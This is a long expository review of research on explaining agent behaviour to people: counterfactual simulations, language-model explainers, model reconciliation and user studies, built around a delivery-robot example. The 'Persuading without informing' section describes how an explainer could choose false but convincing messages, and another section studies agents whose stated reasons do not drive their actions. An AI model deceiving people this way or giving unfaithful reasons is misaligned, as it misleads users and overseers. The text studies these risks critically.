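Amitai and colleagues first identified important decisions as those with the largest differences in Q-value between actions. The resulting videos were almost useless because the car made one odd move, went straight back to its original path, and ended up where it would have been anyway. They therefore switched to choosing decisions based on the last state of each future.

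The car goes back because the agent is rewarded for returning. If the program pushes the first agent out of the right-hand lane, the agent can earn 3 for changing lanes again and then 8 for being back on the right. The alternative lasts for one step, and the agent spends the next six steps undoing it.

A single change can matter more when it is hard to undo. Suppose the delivery robot takes one step into the short corridor, with the slippery part still ahead. Going on would take three more steps and lose an average of 4 from slipping, for a value of −7. Turning back would take one step plus the seven steps of the long corridor, for a value of −8. The robot would go on, so forcing one step is enough to show the worker the short corridor.

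This is less likely when actions are amounts, such as a dose or a steering angle. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) gives the examples of dosing insulin for a diabetic patient and landing a spacecraft. One slightly larger dose or a brief extra burst of thrust may have little effect if the agent can correct it at the next step. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of different actions in such cases. The method of van der Waa and colleagues already does something similar, because its bonus favours the user's suggestion over many steps.

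COViz also shows only one run of each action, so it can miss rare events. If it showed the delivery robot in the short corridor, four out of five videos would end with the robot arriving safely and three steps early.

### Asking for an alternative in ordinary language

*TalkToAgent* lets the user type a question. One language model chooses a suitable tool for answering it, and another describes the resulting charts in words. The test case is an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in connected tanks at the right levels. For "why not?" questions, the system can simulate three kinds of alternative.

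The simplest alternative is a different action that lasts for a set time. For example, a user could ask why the agent didn't set the first pump to 2.5 volts between 4,000 and 4,200 seconds. The agent makes a decision every 20 seconds, so this alternative changes ten decisions in a row, which makes it harder for the agent to undo it immediately.

The user can also ask for a different style of behaviour, such as a more cautious one. The language model turns the word into a number, α, and the program adjusts the agent's actions with the formula

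new action = previous new action + α × (original action − previous new action)

Suppose the agent raised the voltage from 4 to 6 and kept it there. With α = 0.3, the new voltage would rise gradually, to 4.6, then 5.02, then 5.31. With α = 1.5, which represents aggressive control, it would jump to 7 and fall back to 5.5. For "opposite" behaviour, a separate formula reverses the agent's change, so the voltage would fall from 4 to 2.

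This formula replays the agent's original actions in modified form. A truly cautious controller would react to the new water levels its caution produced. The simulation therefore shows the result of delayed or exaggerated actions, which may not be what the user meant by "cautious" or "aggressive".

The third kind of alternative is an entirely different policy, such as an on-off controller, which a language model writes as code. If the code crashes, a second language model suggests how to fix it. If it runs, a third model checks whether the simulated actions match the user's request. In one case, the user asked for the pump to be set to its maximum whenever the water was low, and the check caught a controller that did not always do this. The system stops after ten failed attempts.

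The researchers tested these checks on ten requests, which they repeated seven times. The model that suggests fixes helped the system succeed more often and in fewer attempts, because the system often repeated the same error without it. The checks can still miss a misunderstanding, because the writer and the checker are the same kind of language model and may misread the request in the same way. A safer option would be to show the user a plain description of the alternative and ask whether it is what they meant.

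*TalkToAgent* reports a headline accuracy of 96.7% in matching questions to tools. In its detailed results, from ten repetitions of a 90-question test, accuracy was 97.5% with worked examples in the prompt and 96.6% without them. With the smallest language model, the figures were 88.7% and 85.0%. Accuracy here measures whether the system recognises the type of question, not whether its answer is correct or useful. The researchers also generated the 90 questions themselves, and each one fitted one of the system's five tools. Real users' questions may be less clear, since they often leave out the foil.

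The researchers call the explanation "human-centric" in the paper's subtitle, but no users tested the system. They judged the written answers themselves, using a small number of examples. One answer correctly reports that the on-off controller made the water levels less stable and earned less reward, but it is unknown whether an engineer would understand the agent better after reading it.

### Letting a language model question the simulator

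In *TalkToAgent*, the user has to suggest the alternative, whereas in a system called AXIS, a language model selects what to simulate. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested AXIS on self-driving cars in ten traffic scenarios.

When a user asks why a car moved to the left lane, the language model can query the simulator about what would have happened if the car had stayed in its lane, or rerun the scene without another car. In one scenario, a second car had been merging into the first car's lane. When the model removed the second car, the first stayed in its lane, so the model concluded that the first car had moved over to avoid the second. The model can make up to ten such queries before it writes its final answer. Removing a road user helps to find causes that the person asking may not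 have thought of and that their own foil would not reveal.

AXIS's explanations scored between 7.7% and 17.8% higher for correctness than those from the same language models without a simulator. But the judge was another language model, which compared each explanation with one written by the researchers. AXIS also produces an explanation after every round of questions, and the researchers reported the one the judge rated highest. They did not have several answers to choose from for the models without a simulator. A real user would get the last explanation, not the highest-rated one, so the reported improvement is probably too large.

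The judge also had to predict the car's next action from four options. It was right 53% of the time without an explanation, and between 45% and 73% of the time with explanations from AXIS, depending on which language model wrote them. With two of the five models, the explanations made the judge's predictions slightly worse.

### Whether the wording matches the results

When a language model describes the results of a simulation, it can leave things out or get them wrong. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a system for agents that adjust the angle of mobile phone antennas. A language model turns the user's question into a database search for recorded cases where the agent took a particular action. The researchers tried three language models for describing the results, but the models dropped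 some of the information and presented some of it badly, so the system fills in a fixed template instead.

The system answers questions about when the agent takes an action, such as "When will you uptilt?", and doesn't compare the action with a foil. Its main contribution is a way to check the answers by turning each explanation into a rule, such as "if the signal is weak and interference is low, tilt the antenna up", and testing how often the rules give the same action as the agent.

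Rules that described each feature as either high or low matched the agent's action 74.7% of the time, averaged across the antennas and three standard control tasks. Rules with six levels for each feature matched it 79.8% of the time but made the explanations longer. Terra and colleagues tested the rules on the same recorded data they had used to write them, so the match could be worse in new situations.

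A high score on this test would show that an explanation describes what the agent does, but not that it describes why. A simulation of the foil has a similar limit, because it shows what would happen and not what the agent expected to happen. If the building manager buys a better floor covering and the robot has not yet learned new values, a simulation of the short corridor would show the robot arriving safely every time. This would not explain why the robot still takes the long corridor, but it would show that the choice is now a mistake.

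### Agents that state their own reasons

Some agents are language models, or contain one, and can write out a reason before they act. That reason may not have influenced the action, even if it seems to answer "why not?" without any simulation. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the agent reached its decision.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) examined this question for driving agents that describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre and then plan a path. A strict test would be to replace part of the agent's text and see whether its action changes. If someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right" and the car still goes straight, the text did not control the car.

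The researchers compared one such agent before and after reinforcement learning had improved its driving. For 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions gave different reasons and whether those reasons fitted the scene. Steering improved most reliably when the new version's reasons were better. But driving also improved in some scenes where the reasons did not, including scenes where the old version's reasons had been better. The researchers call the connection between reasoning and driving weak and inconclusive. This is only indirect evidence of unfaithful reasons, because a car can follow its path more precisely without any change in the reason for choosing that path.

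Foutter and colleagues then trained an agent using a program that checks whether the scene, the reasons and the path are consistent with each other. The new agent's reasons were 4% more consistent than those produced with an existing method for aligning reasons and actions, and 18% more consistent than those produced by training only on the accuracy of the path. It also responded 1.6 times as well as an existing agent when the researchers edited images to create rare situations. As they acknowledge, consistency is necessary for a faithful explanation but does not guarantee one. An agent could write a perfectly consistent justification and still choose its path in some other way.

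*Why2Speak* (2026), which studies agents that decide whether to intervene or hold back, similarly warns that more accurate reasons are not evidence of more faithful ones. Before reinforcement learning, the type of intervention in the agent's stated reason matched the correct label 37.8% of the time. This rose to 42.5% after training for accuracy and 47.4% after training that also aimed at faithful reasons. But the researchers found little sign of the intervention type in the model's internal activity before the model began to write, and what they found afterwards could have been a trace of the text it had just written.

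A more direct test is to remove the supposed reason and run the model again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this automatically for language models. In one case, a model made a mistake about a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system gave two quantities in the code neutral names instead of "max" and "min", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had misled it.

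The researchers used thousands of such experiments to test three tools that read a language model's internal activity. A second language model predicted whether a change to the prompt would affect the first one's behaviour. Its predictions were no more accurate with any of the tools than when it read only the conversation. The tools' output often included both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever a statement that one caused the other. Most of the conversations came from ordinary chat, so the result may not apply to every agent that acts over many steps.

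Users of these agents may also want to know whether they should have asked for something else. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) presents a method for answering this, tested on an agent that controls a wireless network. The method uses what happened after the first request to estimate the network conditions at the time, then simulates the new request under those conditions. Running the new request on the current network could mislead the user, because conditions may have changed. The method returns a set of possible outcomes that is guaranteed to contain the true one with high probability. Like the delivery robot's 100 trips, this shows the user a range of results instead of one that may be unusual.

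An engineer could use the same kind of experiment to check an agent's stated reason. If a delivery robot controlled by a language model states that it avoided the short corridor because of a warning about the floor, the engineer can delete the warning and rerun the decision 30 times. If the robot still takes the long corridor every time, the warning did not decide the route, or at least not on its own. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete investigation, with 5 to 15 changes to the prompt, at about $1 to $2. That is cheap enough to investigate an accident, but too slow and expensive for every question a worker asks in passing.

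## Fitting the explanation to what the person already believes

Model reconciliation starts from what the worker already believes, unlike a simulation or a verified reason. It looks for the smallest correction to those beliefs that makes the delivery robot's choice the best one in the worker's own model of the task. For example, worker A underestimates how often the robot slips and worker B underestimates the penalty for a slip, so they need different corrections.

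### The smallest correction

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, introduced this idea for planning programs, which work out a whole sequence of actions from a written model of the task. The model lists the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. Call the robot's model M_R and the person's version of it M_H. An explanation E is a set of changes to M_H, all of which must agree with M_R. It is complete if the robot's plan then costs no more than any other plan:

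cost of the robot's plan in (M_H + E) = lowest cost of any plan in (M_H + E)

A minimally complete explanation is a complete one with the fewest changes. To find it, the program starts from M_H, tries small sets of changes before larger ones, and works out the best plan after each set. The person doesn't have to name a foil, because the robot's plan must do at least as well as every alternative.

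Workers A and B each need one change. A has the right penalty but the wrong chance of a slip, p. The long corridor is best in A's model if

−4 − 20p < −7, so p > 0.15

B has the right chance of a slip but the wrong penalty, c. For B, the condition is

−4 − 0.2c < −7, so c > 15

Both workers already value the lobby at −7.5, so they need no correction there. The original method would give them the robot's actual values, but A needs to learn only that the chance is above 15%, and B only that the penalty is above 15.

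A third worker, C, makes both mistakes and values the short corridor at −4.25. Correcting either mistake alone lowers this only to −5, so C needs both corrections. The two thresholds would not be enough, because each holds only if the other number is right. If C settled on a 16% chance and a penalty of 16, the short corridor would be worth −6.56 and still look better than the long one.

A correction can also stop explaining the plan when the person learns something else. In an example from Chakraborti and colleagues, a Fetch robot has to tuck its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. For someone who knows none of this, "moving requires a tucked arm" is enough to explain why the robot tucks its arm. If they later learn that moving also requires a lowered torso, they will expect the robot to crouch as a separate step, and its plan will look wrong again.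 A monotonic explanation remains valid whatever else the person learns from the robot's model, M_R. Here, that explanation is that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

The researchers tested their program by deleting parts of M_R at random to create M_H. In BlocksWorld, a standard planning problem about stacking blocks, M_H lacked ten facts. The minimally complete explanations contained two or three of them, and the monotonic ones three to five. In a logistics problem with five missing facts, explanations needed four or five, so there was little to leave out. The search also slows down quickly as more facts are missing. On one BlocksWorld problem, it took 18 seconds with three missing facts and almost two hours with ten.

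These tests involved no people. The method assumes that the program has all of M_H and that the person can work out the best plan from it, but a real worker may know every fact and still not find that plan. Explanations of the same length may not be equally good. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites research in which users valued some corrections more than others that were equivalent in theory.

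Reconciliation also treats every disagreement as a gap or an error in the person's model. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) instead turns the user's questions into constraints on the planning problem. A worker could require the robot to use the short corridor and see how good the best plan would then be. This better suits a manager who knows all the facts but cares more about speed than the robot's designers did.

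### Using a foil when the person's knowledge is unknown

*Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) presents HELM, a method that removes the need to know M_H. It assumes that the user has a simplified version of the robot's model, with some facts missing but none wrong. The user names one or more foils, and the program searches for the least detail needed to show why they fail.

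The main example is a Mars rover that returns to its base before collecting a rock sample. The operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. The rover can sample rock only if its battery is above 75%, and it recharges at the base. The operator may or may not know about this and several other limits on the battery and storage.

The program works as follows:

1. It builds simplified versions of the robot's model by leaving out different combinations of facts. If an action depended on a missing fact, the simplified model treats the result of that action as uncertain.
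2. It discards every version in which the foil could not work, because a user who knew that much would not have suggested it. In the rover example, six versions remain.
3. It keeps only the least detailed of these, which leaves two. Any explanation that rules out the foil for the least informed user also rules it out for a user who knows more.
4. For each missing fact, it finds which foils would fail if the user knew it.
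5. It adds the fact with the lowest cost per foil ruled out, and repeats this until no foils remain. The cost of a fact is the number of changes it makes to the user's model.

For the rover, the fact about the 75% battery level is enough. The operator doesn't need to hear about the storage, even if they know nothing about it.

Step 5 is a greedy algorithm, which takes the best immediate option and never revises an earlier choice. Suppose one fact has a weight of 3 and rules out two foils, while another has a weight of 1 and rules out one of them. The algorithm takes the second fact first, because its weight per foil is 1 rather than 1.5. It then still needs the first fact to rule out the remaining foil, which brings the total weight to 4, although the first fact alone would have ruled out both foils with a weight of 3.

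Finding a minimum-cost explanation is NP-complete when posed as a yes-or-no question, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The paper states that the greedy explanation's cost is at most ln k times the minimum, where k is the largest number of foils that a single fact rules out. This can't be right for small k, since ln 1 is 0 and ln 2 is less than 1. The standard bound for this kind of algorithm is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, so with four foils the greedy explanation's cost is at most about 2.1 times the minimum.

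In practice it came much closer. Sreedharan and colleagues tested HELM on 30 problems from each of five standard planning domains, with half of each domain's concepts eligible to be missing from the user's model. With four foils per problem, the average results were:

| Domain | Cost of explaining everything | Cheapest explanation | Greedy explanation | Time for cheapest | Time for greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
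| Barman | 90.7 | 17.2 | 18.5 | 25 s | 10 s |
| Rover | 192.8 | 10.9 | 11.4 | 204 s | 49 s |
| Satellite | 62.7 | 43.3 | 43.9 | 19 s | 6 s |
| Woodworking | 154.0 | 28.6 | 30.4 | 25 s | 12 s |
| Sokoban | 220.7 | 136.4 | 141.9 | 9 s | 5 s |

The greedy explanations were between 1% and 7% larger than the smallest ones that work. The share of possible changes that the user has to consider depends on the domain. The smallest explanation contained about 6% of them in Rover but 69% in Satellite. An explanation of 43 changes is long, even if no smaller one works.

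The researchers also demonstrated the approach on a physical robot that puts away groceries but asks a person to place the sugar jar on a high shelf. A novice who asks why the robot doesn't do this itself learns that it can't reach the shelf. An expert who suggests gripping the jar lower down learns that the robot's hand would hit the table. The foil can thus reveal how much a user knows, since a novice would be unlikely to suggest a particular grip. But the evaluation measured only the cost of explanations and the time to find them, not whether people understood them.

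HELM can't yet produce an explanation for the worker in the delivery building, because it rules out a foil by showing that the foil would not reach the goal, and the robot could easily reach its goal by the short corridor. Another problem is that the workers have wrong numbers as well as missing facts. The greedy algorithm would also fail for worker C, because it assumes that two facts together rule out only the foils that one or the other would rule out alone. Saulières describes a 2022 method by Sreedharan and others that covers part of this gap. Its explanations can also show that the user's alternative would work but at a higher cost than the agent's plan.

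### Learning which messages help

A reinforcement learning agent often has no written model to compare with the person's model, M_H. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) keeps the aim of reconciliation but replaces M_H with a prediction of how people will react.

Designers first prepare a list of messages about the task, such as "the robot slips on one trip in five". The program then has to learn from people which steps in the agent's behaviour make sense to them, and how this changes after they have heard some of the messages. Each training example consists of a single step, the messages the person had heard, and the person's label:

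L(step, messages heard) = 1 if the step makes sense to the person, and 0 if it doesn't

People don't have to describe their beliefs or know what the agent should have done. To explain a run of the agent, the program chooses the set of messages that minimises

cost of the messages + α × number of steps that would still be puzzling

Here α is the weight the designer gives to leaving a step unexplained. Suppose each message adds 1 to the score, α is 3, and the robot's turn into the long corridor is the only puzzling step. For worker A, sending nothing scores 3, the message about how often the robot slips scores 1, the message about the penalty scores 4, and both messages together score 2. The program would therefore send only the message about how often the robot slips, because it has the lowest score.

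In the user study, a warehouse robot takes a detour to an inspection station because it is carrying a fragile box. The researchers recruited 45 people online, gave them the same basic facts and had them label the steps in eight runs. From the second run on, participants received messages from a list of seven, in random order. The researchers removed seven people who had found nothing puzzling in the first run.

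A decision tree trained on the other 38 people's labels scored 0.935 on labels left out of its training. It also predicted that people would accept the detour after hearing only that fragile boxes need inspection at the station. They could work out that this box must be fragile. A program that compared lists of facts would also have told them that the box was fragile.

The score is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how often people labelled a step as sensible. If they labelled most steps that way, a program that always predicted "makes sense" would also score well. The researchers also didn't give the selected message to new people to see whether it worked.

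The method assumes that users start with similar beliefs, which workers A and B do not. If half the training data came from people like A and half from people like B, each message would appear to work only half the time. The program might then send everyone both messages or, if the penalty per message were higher, send half of them the wrong one. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest sorting users into types and learning a separate function L for each. According to Saulières, Soni did this in 2024. Soni's method learns the types from earlier users and infers a new user's type while giving explanations. If the message about slipping doesn't help, for example, the new user is probably more like B than A.

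### Giving corrections at the right moment

Even the smallest correction can be too much to take in at once. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) divide the correction into parts and give each one while the robot carries out its plan, before an action would surprise the person.

In their study, online participants supervised a simulated rover and marked which of its actions were questionable. The instructions left out several facts, such as the rover's limited storage and its need to calibrate its camera. The researchers added two random actions to a plan of 30 and gave participants spatial puzzles to solve at the same time. After removing invalid responses, they had 94 of the original 150 left.

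| When participants received the explanation | Actions judged correctly | Actions marked as questionable |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 80.4% | 7.3 |
| In parts, at arbitrary times | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| In parts, timed to the plan (three versions) | 85.2% to 87.2% | 4.9 to 5.3 |

The timed explanations led to more accurate judgements than the other two conditions (p < 0.001), and participants reported a lower workload. The parts given at arbitrary times did worse than a single long explanation, so shorter messages alone don't explain the benefit.

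The order of corrections may matter too. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (Zhang and Zakershahrak, 2019) gives an example in which Amy wants to go to an outlet shop. Monica tells her that the car is ready, then that the rain will stop, and finally that the shop is closed for a holiday. They end up going to the park. The paper assigns the outlet trip a cost of 5, or 1 with a car and good weather, and the park a cost of 10, or 9 with both. Monica's order changes Amy's expected cost from 5 to 1 and then to 9, a total change of 12. If Monica mentioned the holiday first, the cost would go from 5 to 10 and then to 9, a total change of 6.

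The proposed program chooses the order with the smallest total change in either the plan or its cost. Zhang and Zakershahrak tested how efficiently it runs but left experiments with people for later, so it is still a guess that this total reflects how hard an explanation is to follow.

### Tracking what the person has learned

An explainer that talks to the same person repeatedly can check what they have understood before choosing what to say next. Yeung, Joshi and colleagues (2020) tested a simple way to do this in *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies*. Their experiments used an image classifier rather than an agent. The classifier had to distinguish two similar Japanese characters, and participants had to predict its answers, including its mistakes.

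In each of five rounds, participants saw an explanation, rated it and predicted the classifier's answers for 12 images. Three images came from each of four categories, which were the classifier's correct and incorrect answers for each character. The program then chose an explanation for the category the participant had predicted worst. One experiment used saliency maps, another used typical examples of each category, and the last used both and chose the type the participant had rated higher. Control groups received randomly chosen explanations from the same sets.

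Across the three experiments, 488 people took part fully or partially. Average scores were consistently higher when the program adapted to the participant, whether it showed typical examples alone or together with saliency maps. Adapting made little difference when it showed only saliency maps. Scores varied a lot between people, and the paper reports no significance tests, so this is only suggestive evidence that adapting helps.

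Yeung and colleagues' program detects where a person's predictions fail but not why. In the delivery robot example, it would find that A and B both make mistakes about the short corridor and treat them identically. Choosing the type of explanation by people's ratings is also risky, since people in the motorway studies often preferred explanations that helped them less. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) therefore treats preference and performance as separate aims. In its driving task, a wrong turn leads to a roadblock, and the personalisation program is designed both to match people's preferences and to help them drive well.

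Lee and colleagues base their robot demonstrations on a more detailed model of what a person believes. Their program gives priority to the demonstration that rules out the largest share of what the person might still believe.

In a simplified version of their mud example, suppose the person initially thinks avoiding mud could be worth anywhere from 0 to 10 extra steps to the robot. Seeing the robot take two extra steps to avoid mud narrows the range to between 2 and 10. Seeing it go through mud to save four steps then narrows the range to between 2 and 4, a quarter as wide. Another two-step detour would rule out nothing. The person therefore learns most from a demonstration they would have predicted wrongly.

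In this study, demonstrations chosen using a model of participants' expectations helped on hard layouts and hurt on easy ones. The results suggest that the harm came from introducing too much at once. Participants got 75% of the easy layouts right when the demonstrations covered every feature from the start. They got 91% right when the program introduced the features gradually, equal to the best result among groups whose demonstrations were chosen without such a model. However, gradual introduction made no significant difference in the study as a whole, so this explanation needs further testing.

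### When the guess about the person is wrong

All these methods depend on a guess about what the person believes. In the 2022 study, Lee and colleagues' program estimated how hard each layout would be from the share of a person's likely beliefs that would lead to the right prediction. Participants got 86% right on the layouts it classed as easy, 71% on the medium ones and 40% on the hard ones. This is some evidence that such guesses can be useful, since on average they predicted where people would go wrong.

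This teaching method assumes that people work backwards from the robot's behaviour to its rewards, so it doesn't suit everyone equally well. Narayan sorted participants by how they reasoned and found that those who reasoned roughly this way made the best predictions. Others may need a different kind of lesson. Narayan also had participants correct deliberately wrong demonstrations, a technique from mathematics teaching. The findings suggest that correcting these demonstrations and explaining their reasoning aloud helps people remember the robot's policy for longer.

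Beliefs also change during an explanation, and not always as the program predicts. A worker may miss a message or forget it. If the program had ruled out every belief that conflicted with its earlier messages, it could not account for a later wrong answer. The closed-loop system by Lee and colleagues therefore keeps beliefs that conflict with a demonstration but gives them less weight the more they conflict. If the learner's answers contradict most of the program's assumptions, it resets its model of the learner.

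HELM instead handles uncertainty by covering every user who could have suggested the foil. This is safer when the program can ask only one question, but it may tell experts things they already know. When there are too many facts to give every user, the program could ask a question such as "How often do you think I slip there?"

The smallest correction that fully explains one decision may leave out facts a person needs to predict others. Suppose worker A hears only that the robot slips on more than 15% of trips, which is enough to make sense of today's route. If the manager then reduces the penalty for a slip from 20 to 14 and retrains the robot, it will take the short corridor, which is now worth −6.8. A can't predict this, because as far as A knows, the chance of slipping could be 25%, in which case the short corridor would be worth −7.5 and the robot would still avoid it.

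### Persuading without informing

Reconciliation succeeds when the robot's behaviour looks best to the person, and a false statement can also achieve this. If worker A heard that the penalty for a slip was 100, A would value the short corridor at −4 − 0.05 × 100 = −9 and accept the robot's choice. A would then be wrong about both the penalty and the chance of a slip.

Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to agree with the robot's own model, and they warn that relaxing this rule would allow the robot to deceive people. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* has no such rule and acknowledges that its program would choose a false message from the list if it predicted that people would find the message convincing. Designers can prevent this by checking that each message is true before adding it to the list.

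A lie can also be shorter than a true explanation. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) asked participants to judge a case from a rescue operation in a collapsed building, where a team member takes a complicated route because rubble blocks the direct one in several places. A truthful explanation has to list every blockage, but falsely saying that one particular door is blocked would be enough to explain the route. That lie could seriously harm someone who later needed the door in an emergency.

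An explanation can be faithful to the robot's model and still mislead if the model is wrong. Suppose a new floor covering has reduced the chance of a slip to 5%, but the robot's model still uses the old figure of 20%. Worker A is now right, and the short corridor is the better route. Reconciliation would replace A's true belief with a false one, even though nobody intended to deceive A.

The worker can catch this only if the explanation includes something to check. "I slipped on 9 of my last 45 trips, all before the floor was replaced" gives the worker a reason to object, while "the short corridor is too risky" does not. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that a person who objects could negotiate with the robot and have it update its own model instead.

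A system that models its users can also predict which arguments are likely to persuade them. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, compare this with targeted content on social media, and argue that people would be more guarded if they realised that the platforms were profiling them. One remedy is to show users what the system assumes about them and let them correct any mistakes, which would also make its model of them more accurate.

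Researchers can detect persuasion by measuring more than whether people agree. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) tested explanations delivered through a language model and paid its 131 participants a bonus of up to £5, based on how good a plan they reached. An explanation that only made participants feel satisfied with a poor plan would not have increased their bonus.

Another option is to include mistakes that people ought to notice, as Zakershahrak and colleagues did with their two random actions. They discarded the responses of people who failed to identify these actions, but those are the people an explanation might have made too trusting. However, each of the five groups started with 30 people and lost between 10 and 12, so there is no sign that the timed explanations made people more likely to accept the robot's mistakes.

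## Giving only the differences or describing the whole behaviour

Model reconciliation keeps an explanation short by leaving out what the person already knows. A designer can do the same when describing an agent's whole policy. For workers who know how the old delivery robot behaves, a guide to the new one could list only the places where it acts differently. In an experiment with agents in a maze, people didn't find such a list easier to use than a full description, although Miller's work on everyday explanation suggests that they should.

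### The maze experiment

Narayanan and colleagues compared complete explanations of a policy, which give the agent's action in every state, with contrastive ones, which give the action only in states where it differs from that of a policy the reader already knows. Both kinds were decision trees, in which the reader answers true-or-false questions about the agent's position and the obstacles around it until they reach a leaf that gives the action.

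The maze was a 20-by-20 grid with some squares blocked. In each square the agent could go up, down, left or right, or stay put. The known policy belonged to a fictional player called Alice, and participants had to memorise it. If her vertical position is below 10, Alice moves up. Otherwise she moves down, and if her way is blocked, she stays put. Halfway through the contrastive questions, 98% of participants could still apply this rule correctly.

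A list of differences can be longer than a full description. Suppose there are no obstacles and an agent goes up in every square. The complete tree needs one leaf, "up". The contrastive tree needs two, "same as Alice" below position 10 and "up" elsewhere, even though the agent agrees with Alice in half the squares. If the agent instead copies Alice everywhere except in the leftmost column, where it goes right, the complete tree needs three leaves and the contrastive tree needs two. The length of the contrastive tree depends on how easy it is to describe where the policies differ, so a large overlap doesn't guarantee a short tree.

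The researchers generated policies at random and selected some for each combination of tree sizes. Small trees had 4 or 5 leaves and three levels, while large ones had 9 or 10 leaves and five levels. Participants saw a tree next to a map of the maze and predicted what the agent would do in a marked square. Each person answered eight questions, one with each type of explanation for each combination of sizes.

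The researchers kept 51 of the 87 online participants. The other 36 failed the practice questions twice, so the results apply to people who are fairly comfortable reading decision trees.

| Size of the trees | Response time | Perceived difficulty | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both small | No significant difference (p = 0.052) | Complete easier (p = 0.002) | 86% | 80% |
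| Complete small, contrastive large | Complete faster (p = 0.004) | Complete easier (p = 0.011) | 83% | 72% |
| Both large | Complete faster (p = 0.00007) | No significant difference (p = 0.11) | 90% | 80% |
| Complete large, contrastive small | No significant difference (p = 0.68) | No significant difference (p = 0.23) | 84% | 92% |

(For two large trees, the main text of the paper gives p = 0.007, but the appendix figure of 0.00007 fits the reported t-value of −4.33.)

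Participants were faster with complete explanations, or found them easier, whenever these were no larger than the contrastive ones. Contrastive explanations never did significantly better, even when they were about half the size. None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Contrastive explanations led to more correct answers only in the combination where they were smaller, which is where they should help most, and a study of 51 people could easily miss a real difference of eight percentage points.

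### The cost of looking up the contrast

Narayanan and colleagues suggest that contrastive explanations were slower because participants had to keep Alice's policy in mind. An earlier project by some of the same researchers makes this plausible. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how long people took to use sets of rules for recommending food or medicine to aliens, a subject nobody knew anything about beforehand. They recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed the results of 367.

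Making the rules longer added around 10 seconds to the time people took to answer, while introducing new concepts added around 20. People were also slower when a concept had a name and a separate definition than when the rules spelled it out each time, by about 8 seconds for food and 13 for medicine. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, since names make the individual rules shorter.

"Same as Alice" is also a name with a separate definition, which participants in the maze study had to recall. But a test in the study's appendix, labelled "contrast reference impact", counts against this account because it found no significant effect (p = 0.60). The paper doesn't describe the test, which probably compared questions that ended at "same as Alice" with those that ended at an action. If so, recalling Alice's rule did not in itself slow people down, though keeping it in mind throughout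 could have.

The study's most important limit is that the foil did not come from participants' own expectations. They had learned Alice's policy only minutes earlier and had no reason to expect the agent to behave like her, so the study tests contrast without the human-centred part. To someone who expected Alice's behaviour, "same as Alice" would mean "as you expected". Participants instead had to translate the phrase into an action, a step that the complete tree doesn't require.

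The task also favoured complete explanations. Participants were not puzzled by anything the agent had done, and they could predict an action by looking it up in the complete tree. The researchers kept the trees small enough to fit on the screen. They expect much larger complete explanations to be very difficult to understand, which could favour contrastive ones.

### Agents with explicit beliefs and goals

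*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* reports results more favourable to contrastive explanations. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents act on explicit beliefs and goals, which their programmers arrange in a tree. An explainer can read the reasons for an action from this tree, but has to reconstruct them for a trained neural network. A full explanation lists the agent's goals, beliefs and preferences among options.

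In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card so that it can get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation gives six reasons:

- It wants kitchen coffee.
- It has its own card.
- A staff card is available.
- Ann, a colleague with a coffee machine, is not in her office.
- It prefers using its own card to borrowing one.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the program keeps only the two reasons that bear on this choice: the agent has its own card and prefers to use it. If the question doesn't name a foil, the program keeps any reason relevant to at least one possible foil.

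The paper measures how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones on 1,000 randomly generated trees. As full explanations grew beyond ten reasons, the median contrastive explanation stayed about the same length. The reduction can therefore be much greater than in the maze study, where the smaller trees were about half the size of the larger ones.

A user study then compared full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation. The analysis included 104 of 161 responses, excluding those from people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Participants read about three situations involving a robot that makes pancakes and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. At the end, everyone saw the full and contrastive explanations for each situation and chose between them.

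People preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations and the full one in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. For example, when the robot mixed the ingredients by hand, people preferred "I did this because I do not have a mixer" to a version that added that the robot wanted to make pancakes.

When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, participants preferred the full explanation. The contrastive explanation included only that the robot had a spatula, because the foil was tossing the pancake. It left out that the first side was ready, which someone who had expected the robot to wait would want to know. The paper suggests that this foil didn't match what participants had in mind.

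The same problem probably affected the other case, in which the drone had agreed to guide a rescue worker but flew towards a charging station instead. The contrastive explanation was that it flew there "instead of charging the battery" because it was not yet at the station. Most people would presumably have wondered why it wasn't guiding the rescue worker. The reason was its low battery, which only the full explanation mentioned.

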